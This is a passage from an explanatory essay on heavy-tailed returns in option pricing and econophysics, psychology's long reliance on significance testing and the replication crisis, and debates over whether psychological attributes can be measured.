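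Heavy tails were a more serious problem for option pricing. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, and a call option gives the right to buy. The formula that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Merton published in 1973 assumes that the seller of an option can cancel the risk by holding the underlying share and constantly adjusting the amount. This works if the price moves continuously, but if it jumps, the seller has no time to adjust.

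Economists also could not simply put a stable distribution into the formula. If the logarithm of a share price follows a symmetric stable distribution with an alpha below 2, the expected future price and the expected payoff of a call are both infinite.

Merton's 1976 model avoided both problems but needed an extra assumption, that jumps come from news about single companies. Investors can then diversify the risk away and won't demand payment for bearing it. This makes the option's value a weighted average of Black–Scholes values, one for each possible number of jumps, so the new model kept the original formula as a component. But the assumption fails when the whole market jumps at once, as it did on 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20%.

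Traders changed how they used the formula after that crash. The only input they can't observe is future volatility, so they often run the calculation backwards to find the volatility that would produce the option's market price. If the model is right, this implied volatility is the same for every option on an index that expires on the same date. Before the crash, US index options came fairly close to this. Afterwards, options that paid out only in a steep fall had much higher implied volatilities than the others. Plotted against the strike price, implied volatility often forms a curve known as the volatility smile, though for share indices it usually slopes down.

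Suppose an index is at 100, the interest rate is zero and a one-month put has a strike of 90. The formula values the put at about 1 cent if volatility is 15%, and at 22 cents if it is 25%. A trader who thinks a crash is more likely than the normal curve implies can enter 25% for this put and 15% for one with a strike of 100. The index can't have two volatilities over the same month, so the trader is using the volatility input to correct for the false assumption of a normal curve. Traders kept the formula for quoting and comparing prices, and used a table of adjusted volatilities to account for heavy tails.

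The 1987 crash made the volatility smile much more prominent in index options, but Bouchaud (2026) points out in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* that Bachelier's option data from 1900 already contained one. He also notes that with heavy tails, large hedging errors are inevitable and an option no longer has a single unambiguous price. Adjusted volatilities can match the market's prices, but they do not restore the perfect hedge on which the formula depends.

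### Physicists take up the programme

In the 1990s physicists began to study markets with the tools of statistical physics and named the new field econophysics. They used records of every trade, which had become available as stock exchanges automated, and treated extreme price changes as the main thing to explain.

Infinite variance was also a problem for physicists, because in many of their applications the variance corresponds to a measurable quantity, such as temperature, that has to be finite. Jovanovic and Schinckus (2013), in *Econophysics*, describe their solution, the truncated Lévy process, which the physicist Rosario Mantegna first applied to finance in 1991. It follows a stable distribution over most of its range, but its far tails fall away faster, which makes the variance finite.

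The economist Vilfredo Pareto had repaired his law of incomes in much the same way, by adding a term that made extreme incomes rarer. In an interview with Web of Stories, Mandelbrot dismissed this correction as "just, you know, a face-lift" that left reality unchanged. So even the field that took up Mandelbrot's programme began with the kind of compromise he disliked.

Econophysics grew quickly, but mostly inside physics. It had a textbook by 1999 and official recognition as a branch of physics by 2003, and physics departments taught the courses. Jovanovic and Schinckus cite a count of references to ten leading econophysicists between 2002 and 2008, which found 2,506 in the main physics journals and 401 in the main economics and finance journals. The *Journal of Finance*, the leading finance journal, contained only three references to the key authors.

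The econophysicists had tried to reach economists. Jovanovic and Schinckus surveyed 27 leading members of the field, and a large majority of those who answered had submitted papers to ranked economics journals. The respondents said referees often had trouble with the topic or the method. But few physicists had adapted their models to the concepts economists used, and some were openly contemptuous. Joseph McCauley, for example, compared the graphs in economics textbooks to cartoons. When the physicist Doyne Farmer and the economist Thomas Lux edited a joint issue of an economics journal in 2008, they complained of arrogance on both sides.

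The models used by econophysicists and financial economists were more alike than the division between the two groups suggests. Bouchaud, an econophysicist, accepts that the tails of returns are too thin for a stable distribution. One of the best-known models in econophysics, the multifractal random walk, multiplies a nearly normal draw by a volatility that changes over time, and ARCH has the same structure. The main difference is that volatility in the multifractal random walk has a much longer memory and varies over many time scales at once.

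### Did economists follow the evidence or protect their tools?

Salazar argues that economists dropped the stable model because its mathematics was intractable and because it clashed with equilibrium theory, which explains prices as the balance of supply and demand among rational investors. The first reason has good support, including Fama's own explanation in 1970. It also fits the fact that physicists took another two decades to find a usable version.

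The second reason is weaker, since Fama's definition of efficiency doesn't require a finite variance. Salazar also writes, incorrectly, that empirical tests invariably supported Mandelbrot. Studies by Officer in 1972 and by Blattberg and Gonedes in 1974 found evidence against the stable model.

Jovanovic and Schinckus argue that finance kept its methods in large part because of how economists built the discipline. In the 1960s American business schools began hiring economists, who brought probability theory with them and took over the existing finance journals. The University of Chicago created a database of monthly share prices going back to 1926. Courses, textbooks and computer programs came to rely on the normal curve, so anyone who rejected it would have had to replace all of them at once.

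Even the Chicago database had a bias against extremes. Its creators suspected an error whenever a price moved by more than 10% plus a dollar in one month (more than $6 for a $50 share) and moved back by a similar amount in the next. This was a sensible way to find typing mistakes, but it meant that only large reversals had to pass this check.

This account better explains why the normal curve was hard to dislodge than why the stable model failed. In trading records from the 1990s, physicists found tail exponents near 3, which is too high for a stable distribution. Yet Jovanovic and Schinckus write that these records gave firm proof of Mandelbrot's idea that prices follow stable processes.

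De Bruin and Walter blame a research habit they call model tinkering. When data contradict a theory, researchers keep the theory and add a component to account for the data, as Ptolemy's followers added epicycles (small circles on top of larger ones) to the planets' orbits. Merton built his jumps from normal draws, and Engle got heavy tails from normal draws with a changing scale.

But de Bruin and Walter also explain when an addition is legitimate. Physicists accept the complication of air resistance in the theory of falling bodies because it is a real cause that they had left out. By that standard, ARCH is closer to air resistance than to an epicycle. Turbulent days do come in bunches, and the model's forecasts of the next day's volatility can be tested. The charge of tinkering applies much better to choosing a separate volatility for each option, because that adjustment reproduces market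 prices without explaining them.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie discusses the episode in a chapter of *An Engine, Not a Camera* called "Tests, Anomalies, and Monsters". The philosopher Imre Lakatos used "monster" to mean a counterexample so awkward that mathematicians redraw their definitions to exclude it. Infinite variance was a monster for economists, who could accept large price changes as long as the variance stayed finite.

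The simplest rival explanation is that economists followed the evidence. They accepted heavy tails, which were real, and rejected infinite variance, which later data mostly contradict. Fama gives a slightly different explanation in *Fama on Taleb*, saying that interest in the subject faded after about ten years because the tails made little difference to most of the theory.

The order of events counts against the evidence-based explanation for the early years. When Fama described economists' reluctance in 1970, he still thought the evidence favoured stable distributions, and he attributed the reluctance to a shortage of techniques. Officer's results came two years later, and the large trading datasets nearly thirty years later. Economists first kept a finite variance for convenience, and later evidence showed that they had been largely right. After 1972, researchers had good scientific reasons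 to prefer models like Clark's and Engle's.

After Mandelbrot's critique, economists gave up the claim that returns are normal, but most of their older results stood. According to de Bruin and Walter, most business-school teaching is still traditional, even though research has moved on. Whether the older methods are good enough depends on who relies on them. Fama wrote that passive investors need to know only that extreme returns are more common than the normal curve implies. That is fair for someone who holds a diversified portfolio without borrowing, but much less so for a trader who sells crash insurance, or a fund that has borrowed twenty times its capital and would be wiped out by a 5% fall.

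## Why did significance testing survive decades of criticism?

Psychologists mostly agreed with the critics of significance testing but kept using it. The critics rarely thought they were saying anything controversial. Bakan (1966), in *The Test of Significance in Psychological Research*, described his argument as what "everybody knows", and Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, expected neither psychologists nor statisticians to disagree with him. Yet the test kept spreading. Fidler (2006), in *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?*, cites surveys of leading psychology journals in which the share of articles using it was 81.5% in the mid-1950s, 94% in the late 1990s and 98% in 2003. The surveys covered different journals, so the exact rise is uncertain, but decades of criticism clearly didn't reduce the test's use.

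### How the test works

Suppose a psychologist thinks a training method improves memory. She starts from the null hypothesis, which usually states that the method has no effect. She trains half her participants and compares the two groups' average scores. If the p-value is below 0.05, she rejects the null hypothesis and counts the result as support for her theory.

A researcher testing whether training raises scores can report an effect that doesn't exist or miss one that does. The 0.05 threshold limits the first error. The risk of the second depends on the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. If training raises scores by half a standard deviation, which psychologists call a medium effect, a test with 64 people in each group has 80% power. With 20 in each group, power is about 34%.

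### What the critics objected to

In *The Fallacy of the Null-Hypothesis Significance Test*, Rozeboom (1960) invented a graduate student called Igor Hopewell to show how arbitrary the result of a significance test can be. The dominant theory predicts that a certain treatment has no effect on learning, and a rival theory predicts a gain of 10. Hopewell observes a gain of 8.5 with a standard error of 5. This is 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the 2.09 he needs to reject the dominant theory, so he accepts it. But if he had used the rival's prediction as the null hypothesis, he would have accepted the rival theory, because the observed gain is only 1.5 away from 10. The rival theory also fits the data much better. Rozeboom concluded that an experiment should change how strongly scientists believe a hypothesis, instead of forcing them to accept or reject it.

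Many psychologists also thought the p-value was the probability that the null hypothesis was true. Cohen (1994), in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, used a screening test for schizophrenia to show why it isn't. About 2% of adults have the condition, and the test is correct for 95% of them and 97% of everyone else. Only 3% of healthy adults test positive, but among 1,000 adults, about 30 of the 50 who test positive are healthy. Similarly, a result can be improbable if the null hypothesis is true, while the null hypothesis is still probable given the result. Cohen cites a study by Michael Oakes in which 68 of 70 academic psychologists confused these two probabilities. In the same study, 42 of the 70 believed that a result with a p-value of 0.01 would be significant again in 99% of repetitions.

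Bakan's main objection was that the null hypothesis is almost never exactly true. He divided about 60,000 test-takers from across the United States in arbitrary ways, such as by which side of the Mississippi they lived on, and every difference in their scores was significant. Meehl and David Lykken found much the same among more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They compared 45 variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and 91% of the pairs were significantly related.

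Meehl argued that better experiments make psychological theories easier to confirm. Most of these theories predict only the direction of a difference. A large enough study will almost always find some difference, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting its direction. Physical theories usually predict a number, so a more precise measurement is a harder test for them.

Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, compared significance testing with weather forecasting. Nobody is impressed by a theory that predicts rain sometime in April, but one that correctly predicts how many inches will fall on particular days deserves attention. He called psychology's reliance on rejecting null hypotheses "one of the worst things that ever happened in the history of psychology".

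The objection that the null hypothesis is implausible is strongest for comparisons between existing groups, such as easterners and westerners, who differ in many ways. An effect of zero, or very close to it, is much more plausible in a randomized experiment, and Cohen accepted that the test might be valid there.

These arguments show that researchers draw conclusions the test can't support, but none shows that the test has the wrong error rate. They were easy to concede because a psychologist could agree with all of them and still run the test correctly.

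### How many significant findings are false?

Critics also questioned the error rate in the published literature. Cohen surveyed the 1960 volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology* and found that the median power to detect a medium effect was 0.46. With that power, fewer than half of such studies would find a significant result even if every hypothesis were true. Bakan noted that the published studies had found significant results anyway, and inferred that journals were selecting them. He called the system "a kind of scientific roulette", in which lucky or persistent researchers got published. A significant result also tended to discourage further research on the question, so errors were unlikely to be corrected.

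Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, put this into a formula. If *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses that a field tests, the share of significant findings that are true is

(power × *R*) / (power × *R* + threshold).

Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a power of 37% and a significance threshold of 0.05. They detect 37 of the real effects and get 45 false positives from the other 900 hypotheses, so 55% of their significant findings are false.

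Ioannidis then added bias, which he defined as the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive. The last column of this table assumes 10% bias.

| Hypotheses that are true | Power | False share of significant findings, no bias | False share, 10% bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 6% | 15% |
| 50% | 37% | 12% | 25% |
| 10% | 80% | 36% | 61% |
| 10% | 37% | 55% | 75% |

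"Why Most Published Research Findings Are False," by Ioannidis, depends on an assumption about what share of tested hypotheses are true, and nobody knows that share for psychology. The paper estimates that when a hypothesis starts with even odds of being true, a positive finding from a good randomized trial is true about 85% of the time.

The formula also seems to conflict with the claim that null hypotheses are never exactly true. The psychologist Frank Schmidt concluded from that claim that false positives never happen. But the conflict mostly disappears if a positive result counts as false whenever the effect is negligible.

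### Why the early reforms failed

Low power was the easiest problem to fix, because a researcher only needs to look up the required sample size and recruit that many people. Cohen published a handbook for this in 1969. By 1992, when he published *A Power Primer*, researchers also had about a dozen computer programs for it, and popular statistics textbooks covered the subject.

*Do Studies of Statistical Power Have an Effect on the Power of Studies?* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 1989) repeated Cohen's survey on the journal's 1984 volume. Median power had fallen from 0.46 to 0.37 because researchers were using stricter thresholds when they ran several tests. Only 2 of 64 experiments mentioned power, and none estimated it. Some researchers hoped to confirm the null hypothesis and took a nonsignificant result as confirmation. Median power in those cases was as low as 0.25, so a typical study would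 have missed a medium effect three times out of four.

Psychologists thus had a usable alternative to guessing their sample sizes, but little reason to use it. Suppose a laboratory can recruit 640 people, and every effect it tests for is real and medium-sized. Five studies of 128 people would produce four significant results on average. Twenty studies of 32 people would produce about five, despite a power of only 27%. If journals mainly publish significant results, a researcher who needs publications does better by running small studies.

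Reformers also wanted researchers to report confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If a treatment raises scores by an estimated 6 points, with an interval from 1 to 11, readers can see the likely size of the effect and its uncertainty. Intervals help most when the units are meaningful, and researchers separately disagree about whether psychological scores measure quantities at all.

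Medicine adopted confidence intervals quickly. Fidler reports that Kenneth Rothman, an editor at the *American Journal of Public Health*, told authors in the mid-1980s to remove all references to significance. Between 1982 and 1986, the share of articles relying only on p-values fell from 63% to 6%, and the share with confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%. Other leading journals made similar changes, an international committee of medical editors supported them, and a new textbook came with software for calculating the intervals. By 2003, about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals reported intervals.

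Several editors of psychology journals tried the same thing in the 1990s, but Fidler found that any changes were small, soon faded and rarely spread to other journals. Textbooks that gave psychologists comparable support appeared only in the 2000s. The American Psychological Association's 1994 publication manual encouraged authors to report effect sizes, but Wilkinson (1999) says in *Statistical Methods in Psychology Journals* that this encouragement had a negligible effect.

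Wilkinson wrote for a task force that the association had set up after Cohen's article and that Cohen co-chaired. The task force considered banning the test but decided against it, as Macmillan's *Should Hypothesis Tests Be Banned?* recounts. The task force asked authors to report effect sizes and intervals and to explain how they chose their sample sizes. Seven years later, Fidler saw little sign that journals had changed.

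Medicine's success was also more limited than it looks from the numbers. "Editors can lead researchers to confidence intervals but they can't make them think" (Fidler and colleagues, 2004) found that medical researchers reported intervals but seldom used them to draw conclusions. A 95% interval that excludes zero usually corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, so researchers can still use an interval as a significance test. The research methods blog Data Colada examined ten psychology papers that used a kind of analysis for which the standard software gave intervals instead of p-values. All ten treated the intervals as a pass-or-fail test, and none discussed the size or precision of the effect.

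It was also unclear whether confidence intervals were easier to understand than p-values. Fidler showed 55 ecology students a nonsignificant result from a low-powered study. When the result came with a p-value, 44% wrongly took it as evidence of no effect, compared with 18% when it came with an interval. But in another experiment with 180 students, only 22% picked the right description of an interval, and 73% wrongly thought that a 90% interval is wider than a 95% one.

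The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues in *The Earth is Flat* (2019), a post on the Replication Index blog, that Cohen had little impact because he attacked the wrong problem. Cohen worried that significance tests merely confirmed what psychologists already knew. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bakan warned in 1966 that the literature was full of false positives, and that warning didn't change practice either.

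### What changed after 2010

In 2011 the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed how easily ordinary research practices could produce false positives. They simulated experiments with no real effect and let the researcher make a few convenient choices after seeing the data.

| Choice | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and report whichever works, or their average | 9.5% |
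| Add ten people per group if the first result isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Try the analysis with and without gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one if that helps | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

"False-Positive Psychology" used flexible choices in data collection and analysis to "show", with real data, that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). Earlier critics had mostly argued about what a correctly run test could prove. This paper argued that such choices produced false positives more often than the tests' stated error rate, and psychologists could recognize their own habits in them.

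The Open Science Collaboration, organized by the psychologist Brian Nosek, then repeated 100 studies from three leading journals, using the original materials where possible, according to PsyStat Nexus' *The Replication Crisis*. Evidensity, a site that summarizes research, reports that in the results, published in 2015, 97% of the original studies had found significant effects, compared with 36% of the replications, and that the replication effects were about half as large on average. The replications had an average power of about 92% to detect effects of the original size, so about 89 should have succeeded if the original estimates had been accurate.

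The results show that a significant finding in a leading journal was weak evidence of an effect as large as the one reported. Selection for significance exaggerates effects, because a small study can pass the threshold only if it happens to find a large difference. The results do not show that 64% of the original findings were false, since a real effect much smaller than the original estimate could easily fail to reach significance.

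A larger project later tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 across the social and behavioural sciences. According to The College Fix, about half of them replicated, though the exact rate depended on the measure of success.

Journals responded by changing what they asked of authors. The Association for Psychological Science's *There's Life Beyond .05* describes rules at *Psychological Science* that require authors to state that they have disclosed excluded variables and additional experimental conditions. These rules target the choices in the 2011 simulation. The journal also invited authors to use effect sizes and intervals, but did not require them to.

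Registered reports go further by removing the reward for a significant result. The journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and promises to publish the study whatever the result. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

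Researchers chose whether to use registered reports, so some of this gap could reflect the kinds of hypotheses they submitted. More than half of the registered reports were replications, and the researchers may have doubted the original findings. But even among the original studies, the rate of supported hypotheses was only 50%. Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so selective publication and flexible analysis are the most likely explanation for much of the difference.

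### Ban the test, change the threshold or change the incentives?

Some methodologists still want journals to drop p-values. *Should Significance Tests be Banned?* (Shrout, 1997) introduced a debate about the idea by noting that decades of discussion had apparently had no impact. Ronald Fricker and colleagues examined 31 papers that *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* published in the year after its 2015 ban on p-values, and found several whose authors claimed more than their data supported. Without a test, authors could present small, noisy differences as findings.

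The psychologist Robert Abelson, who chaired the task force with Cohen and Robert Rosenthal, had predicted trouble of this kind. According to a University of Delaware bibliography, he defended the significance test as a direct answer to critics, who often say that a study's result could be due to chance. He wanted researchers to use intervals and effect sizes more but thought banning the test unwise. Even Cohen warned against looking for "a magic alternative", and he supported tests in which the null hypothesis is a theory's own numerical prediction.

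In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed keeping significance tests but lowering the threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. If 10% of tested hypotheses are true and studies have 80% power at the old threshold, 36% of significant findings are false. With the same number of participants, the lower threshold cuts that share to 8% but also reduces power to about 50%. Restoring the lost power would take about 70% more participants.

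Those figures assume no bias. If researchers still turned one in ten negative analyses into positive ones, 63% of findings would be false at the new threshold, slightly more than before. Bias would probably fall, because it is harder to push a p-value below 0.005 than below 0.05. The main uncertainty in the case for a lower threshold is how much bias would fall.

Lakens and colleagues replied that researchers should choose and justify a threshold for each study, because the harm done by false positives and false negatives varies. A false positive matters little in a cheap pilot study but a great deal if a school system will adopt a programme because of it. Some evidence suggests that no single threshold suits every literature. Replication Index reports estimates of the share of false positives, based on the spread of published test results. In one analysis, a threshold of 0.005 kept that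 share to about 2%. In some other literatures 0.01 was enough to keep it below 5%, while in a few even 0.001 was not. If authors choose their own threshold, they could justify whichever one their results pass, unless they have to commit to it before seeing the data.

Others would leave the significance threshold alone and change what journals reward, and the evidence favours starting with that change. A lower threshold does little against selective reporting, and confidence intervals did not stop researchers from thinking in terms of pass or fail. Registered reports address the reason researchers seek significant results, because journals accept these studies before the results are known.

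### What psychology absorbed

Published p-values give some indication of whether studies have improved. If a field tested only effects that don't exist, 80% of its significant p-values would fall between 0.01 and 0.05. If all the effects were real, the share would be about 54% with a power of 37%, and 26% with a power of 80%. We would therefore expect p-values to shift lower if researchers were running larger studies or testing better hypotheses.

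Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, found such a shift in 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024. The typical study in every branch of the field now reports markedly stronger p-values, and articles with strong p-values are more likely to appear in top journals and to be cited. Selective reporting could also produce some strong p-values, but the shift, together with the new journal rules, suggests that psychologists have acted on much of the criticism of small samples and flexible analysis in their new work.

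Researchers have accommodated the older objections of Rozeboom, Meehl and Cohen without fully resolving them. Effect sizes and intervals now often appear beside the p-value, but the p-value still usually decides whether there is a finding. Most theories still predict a direction rather than a number, so even a p-value of 0.001 doesn't answer Meehl's objection that rejecting the null hypothesis is a weak test of such theories. Most older results have also gone unchallenged, because the large replication projects have retested only a few hundred claims. Bogdan found that robust research still doesn't bring psychologists a corresponding career advantage, so the incentive that kept researchers from following Cohen's handbook on statistical power has weakened at the journals but not disappeared.

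## How did psychology answer the charge that it does not measure?

Larger samples and registered reports make psychological findings easier to repeat, but they can't show that an anxiety score measures anxiety, or that anxiety can be put on a numerical scale at all. Physicists pressed this objection in the 1930s. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to decide whether sensations can be measured. It became known as the Ferguson Committee, after its chairman, the physicist Allan Ferguson.

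### Can sensations be added?

The dispute went back to the nineteenth century. Gustav Fechner founded the measurement of sensation in 1860. His unit was the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can notice. If one tone was ten such steps louder than another, he counted the difference in loudness as ten units. In 1882 Johannes von Kries objected that nobody had shown that these steps add up as centimetres do. Fechner dismissed philosophical objections as "mere writing in the sand" (quoted in Michell, 1997, *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*).

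Michell describes an experiment that could have tested the assumption. A listener hears two series of three tones and compares the gaps in loudness. If the listener judges that the gap between the first two tones is the same in both series, and that the gap between the last two is too, then the gap between the first and third tones should also sound the same. If it doesn't, differences in loudness are not additive.

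The committee eventually focused on the sone scale of loudness, which the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to create. Listeners judged the ratio between the loudness of two tones, and a tone that seemed twice as loud got twice the number on the scale.

The physicist Norman Campbell, a member of the committee, had argued that measurement requires objects to satisfy two laws. They can be put in a consistent order, and they can be combined in a way that behaves like addition. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (Reese, 1943) describes these laws in detail. Weights satisfy both laws, because two equal weights on one pan of a balance outweigh either alone, and it makes no difference which goes on first. Nobody had a comparable way of adding two sensations of loudness. One member of the committee concluded that any numerical law relating sensation to stimulus was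 "not merely false" but "in fact meaningless" until someone gave addition a meaning for sensations.

Physicists did not hold all their own quantities to this rule. Temperature breaks it, because mixing two cups of water at 40 degrees doesn't produce water at 80. Campbell allowed for quantities like density, which physicists calculate from mass and volume, but his colleague John Guild held that temperature was not measurable "in the true sense of the term". Reese also noticed that the physicists wanted objects physically placed together, although Campbell's laws didn't require this. He suspected they had generalized from methods that happened to work for length and weight.

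The 19 members published their final report in 1940 without agreeing. Some of them, perhaps all, admitted that new facts might change their minds, but said that no experimental method then in general use could supply those facts.

### Stevens changes the definition

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that the committee was arguing about the meaning of a word. He defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules" and distinguished four types of scale.

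| Scale | What the numbers convey | Example | Suitable summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | numbers on football shirts | most common value |
| Ordinal | order | hardness of minerals | median |
| Interval | order and equal differences | temperature in Celsius | mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | all of these and equal ratios | length | any of these, and percentage comparisons |

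Stevens also gave a rule for choosing statistics. A statistic suits a scale if changing the numbers in any way the scale permits doesn't change what the statistic identifies. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, doesn't change which of two cities is warmer on average. An ordinal scale permits any change that keeps the order, and such a change can reverse which of two groups has the higher mean, so the mean doesn't suit an ordinal scale.

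The Mohs scale of mineral hardness shows why. It ranks minerals by which can scratch which, with talc at 1, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. Reese reports that later methods of measuring hardness put a larger gap between corundum and diamond than between talc and corundum. On the Mohs scale, a piece of talc and a diamond average 5.5, well below the average of 9 for two pieces of corundum. But if we move diamond to 20 to reflect the larger gap, the talc and diamond average 10.5, which is above the corundum's 9.

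The same thing can happen with a questionnaire. Suppose patients rate their anxiety from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Three patients answer 3, 3 and 3 after one therapy, and three answer 1, 2 and 5 after another. The averages are 3 and 2.67, so the second therapy looks better. If extreme anxiety should count as 9 instead of 5, the second average becomes 4 and the first therapy looks better. The medians are 3 and 2 with either scoring.

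Some comparisons are more robust. If one group has at least as large a share of patients above every point on the scale as the other group, its average cannot fall below the other's under any recoding that keeps the order. A researcher can check this in a few minutes by comparing the two sets of answers.

Stevens conceded that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, and that, strictly, means and standard deviations should not be used with them. But he saw little point in outlawing the practice and advised caution instead. He claimed "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for it because it often led to fruitful results.

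Almost all psychologists adopted Stevens's definition. In a university psychology library, Michell found 44 books from the early 1950s to the early 1990s that defined measurement. Of these, 39 used a version of Stevens's definition, and none used the traditional one from physics, in which measuring means finding the ratio of a quantity to a unit of the same kind. In *Measurement in Psychology*, a review of a later book by Michell, Shalizi points out that social security numbers are measurements of people under Stevens's definition.

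### A stricter answer

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to test for a quantity without physically adding anything. Their theory, conjoint measurement, applies when two factors affect an outcome that we can at least rank. It gives conditions under which the outcome can be represented as the sum of two numbers, one for each factor.

Suppose weak, average and strong readers answer questions on three texts, and we record the percentage they get right.

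| | Hard text | Medium text | Easy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak readers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Average readers | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Strong readers | 45 | 70 | 90 |

The most basic condition is that the order of the readers should be the same for every text, and the order of the texts the same for every reader. The table passes. A more demanding condition is double cancellation, which uses three comparisons:

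1. Weak readers do better on the medium text (30) than average readers do on the hard one (20). So moving from the hard text to the medium one helps more than moving from weak to average reading ability.
2. Average readers do better on the easy text (80) than strong readers do on the medium one (70). So moving from medium to easy helps more than moving from average to strong.
3. If the effects add up, moving all the way from hard to easy must therefore help more than moving from weak to strong. Weak readers should do better on the easy text than strong readers do on the hard one, but they score 40 against 45.

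The table fails, and stretching or squeezing the percentage scale can't change that, because the argument uses only the order of the scores. Passing wouldn't prove that reading ability is a quantity, since a larger table might still fail, but psychologists now had a prediction that could turn out to be false. The Ferguson Committee had thought this kind of evidence was out of reach.

Few psychologists ran such tests. In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff called conjoint measurement and related work a revolution that never happened. Cliff's reasons, as Michell summarizes them, were that the mathematics was hard, that nobody had shown that the theory produced powerful empirical results, and that the theory had trouble handling error. Cliff also mentioned psychologists' habits of work and thought. Louis Narens and Luce rejected his suggestion that the theorists were to blame.

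If each percentage in the reading example comes from 100 independent answers, the gap between 40 and 45 has a standard error of about 7 points, so random error could easily have produced the violation. The gap would reach two standard errors only with nearly 800 answers per cell. According to Luce's obituary on Decision Science News, the work mostly concerned idealized settings without error. Most psychologists therefore could not use conjoint measurement as a substitute, because their data are noisy and their questionnaires rarely have this design.

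Michell adds that anyone who accepted Stevens's definition had no reason to look for a substitute. Under that definition, assigning numbers by a rule is already measurement, so a test that might show otherwise would only be an obstacle.

### Construct validity

Psychologists who built tests worried more about whether a score reflected the attribute the test was named after. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test, and it distinguished four types of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict a later outcome, concurrent validity if they agree with an outcome measured at about the same time, and content validity if its questions are a fair sample of the relevant material. Construct validity applies to attributes like anxiety, for which no single outcome or set of questions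 can serve as the standard.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed judging such a test together with a theory of the attribute. A theory of anxiety might predict that anxious people avoid public speaking, have racing hearts before an exam and become calmer with therapy. If the scores fit these predictions, both the test and the theory gain support. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and one result usually can't show which.

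In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more specific check, which was to measure several traits, each by several methods. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement between measures of different traits. Suppose a psychologist measures anxiety and irritability with questionnaires and ratings by friends. If the two measures of anxiety have a correlation of 0.6 (where 1 is perfect agreement) and the two questionnaires have a correlation of 0.2, both kinds of evidence support the measures. If the figures are reversed, the questionnaires probably share something unrelated to either trait, such as people's tendency to agree with any statement they read.

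Later theorists disagreed about whether validity is a property of a test or of how people interpret and use its scores. In 1989 Samuel Messick treated it as a single judgment about whether evidence supports both the interpretation of a score and the actions people take because of it, including the consequences of those actions. Michael Kane asked testers to write out and defend each step from a person's answers to the final decision. In 2004 Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued for a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores.

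These accounts lead to different verdicts. Suppose a school uses an anxiety questionnaire to choose pupils for counselling.

| Account | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | Scores repeatedly behave differently from what a well-supported theory of anxiety predicts |
| Campbell and Fiske | Scores agree more with an irritability questionnaire than with friends' ratings of anxiety |
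| Messick | Scores partly reflect reading skill, so the school sends poor readers to counselling they don't need |
| Kane | One step lacks support, such as the claim that high scorers benefit from counselling |
| Borsboom | No single attribute causes the answers, because pupils are reporting several unrelated worries |

The questionnaire could meet Kane's standard, by picking out pupils who benefit from counselling, and still fail Borsboom's. Borsboom's definition is the clearest, but psychologists can rarely observe whether an attribute causes the answers. The other accounts are easier to apply, but they set no fixed point at which a test fails. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) complains that the criteria for a measure are unclear. If two measures of anxiety correlate at 0.3, a researcher can report this as support for their validity, while a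 critic can call it a failure.

Convergent and discriminant evidence doesn't answer the physicists' objection either. Stevens listed the ordinary correlation coefficient among the statistics that need an interval scale. Psychologists who use it to validate an ordinal questionnaire therefore assume part of what the Ferguson Committee doubted.

### Michell's charge and the replies

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, revived the physicists' criticism in the 1990s but dropped their demand for physical addition. He argued that psychologists need to find out whether an attribute is a quantity before they build instruments to measure it, and that they had skipped the first step. He blamed the belief that real science must be quantitative and the demand for practical tests; by 1922, three million children a year were taking mental tests.

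In 2000 Michell's *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* called psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, a pathology of science. He meant that psychologists had accepted a hypothesis without seriously testing it, and had then ignored or disguised their failure to test it. His example of the disguise was Stevens's definition of measurement.

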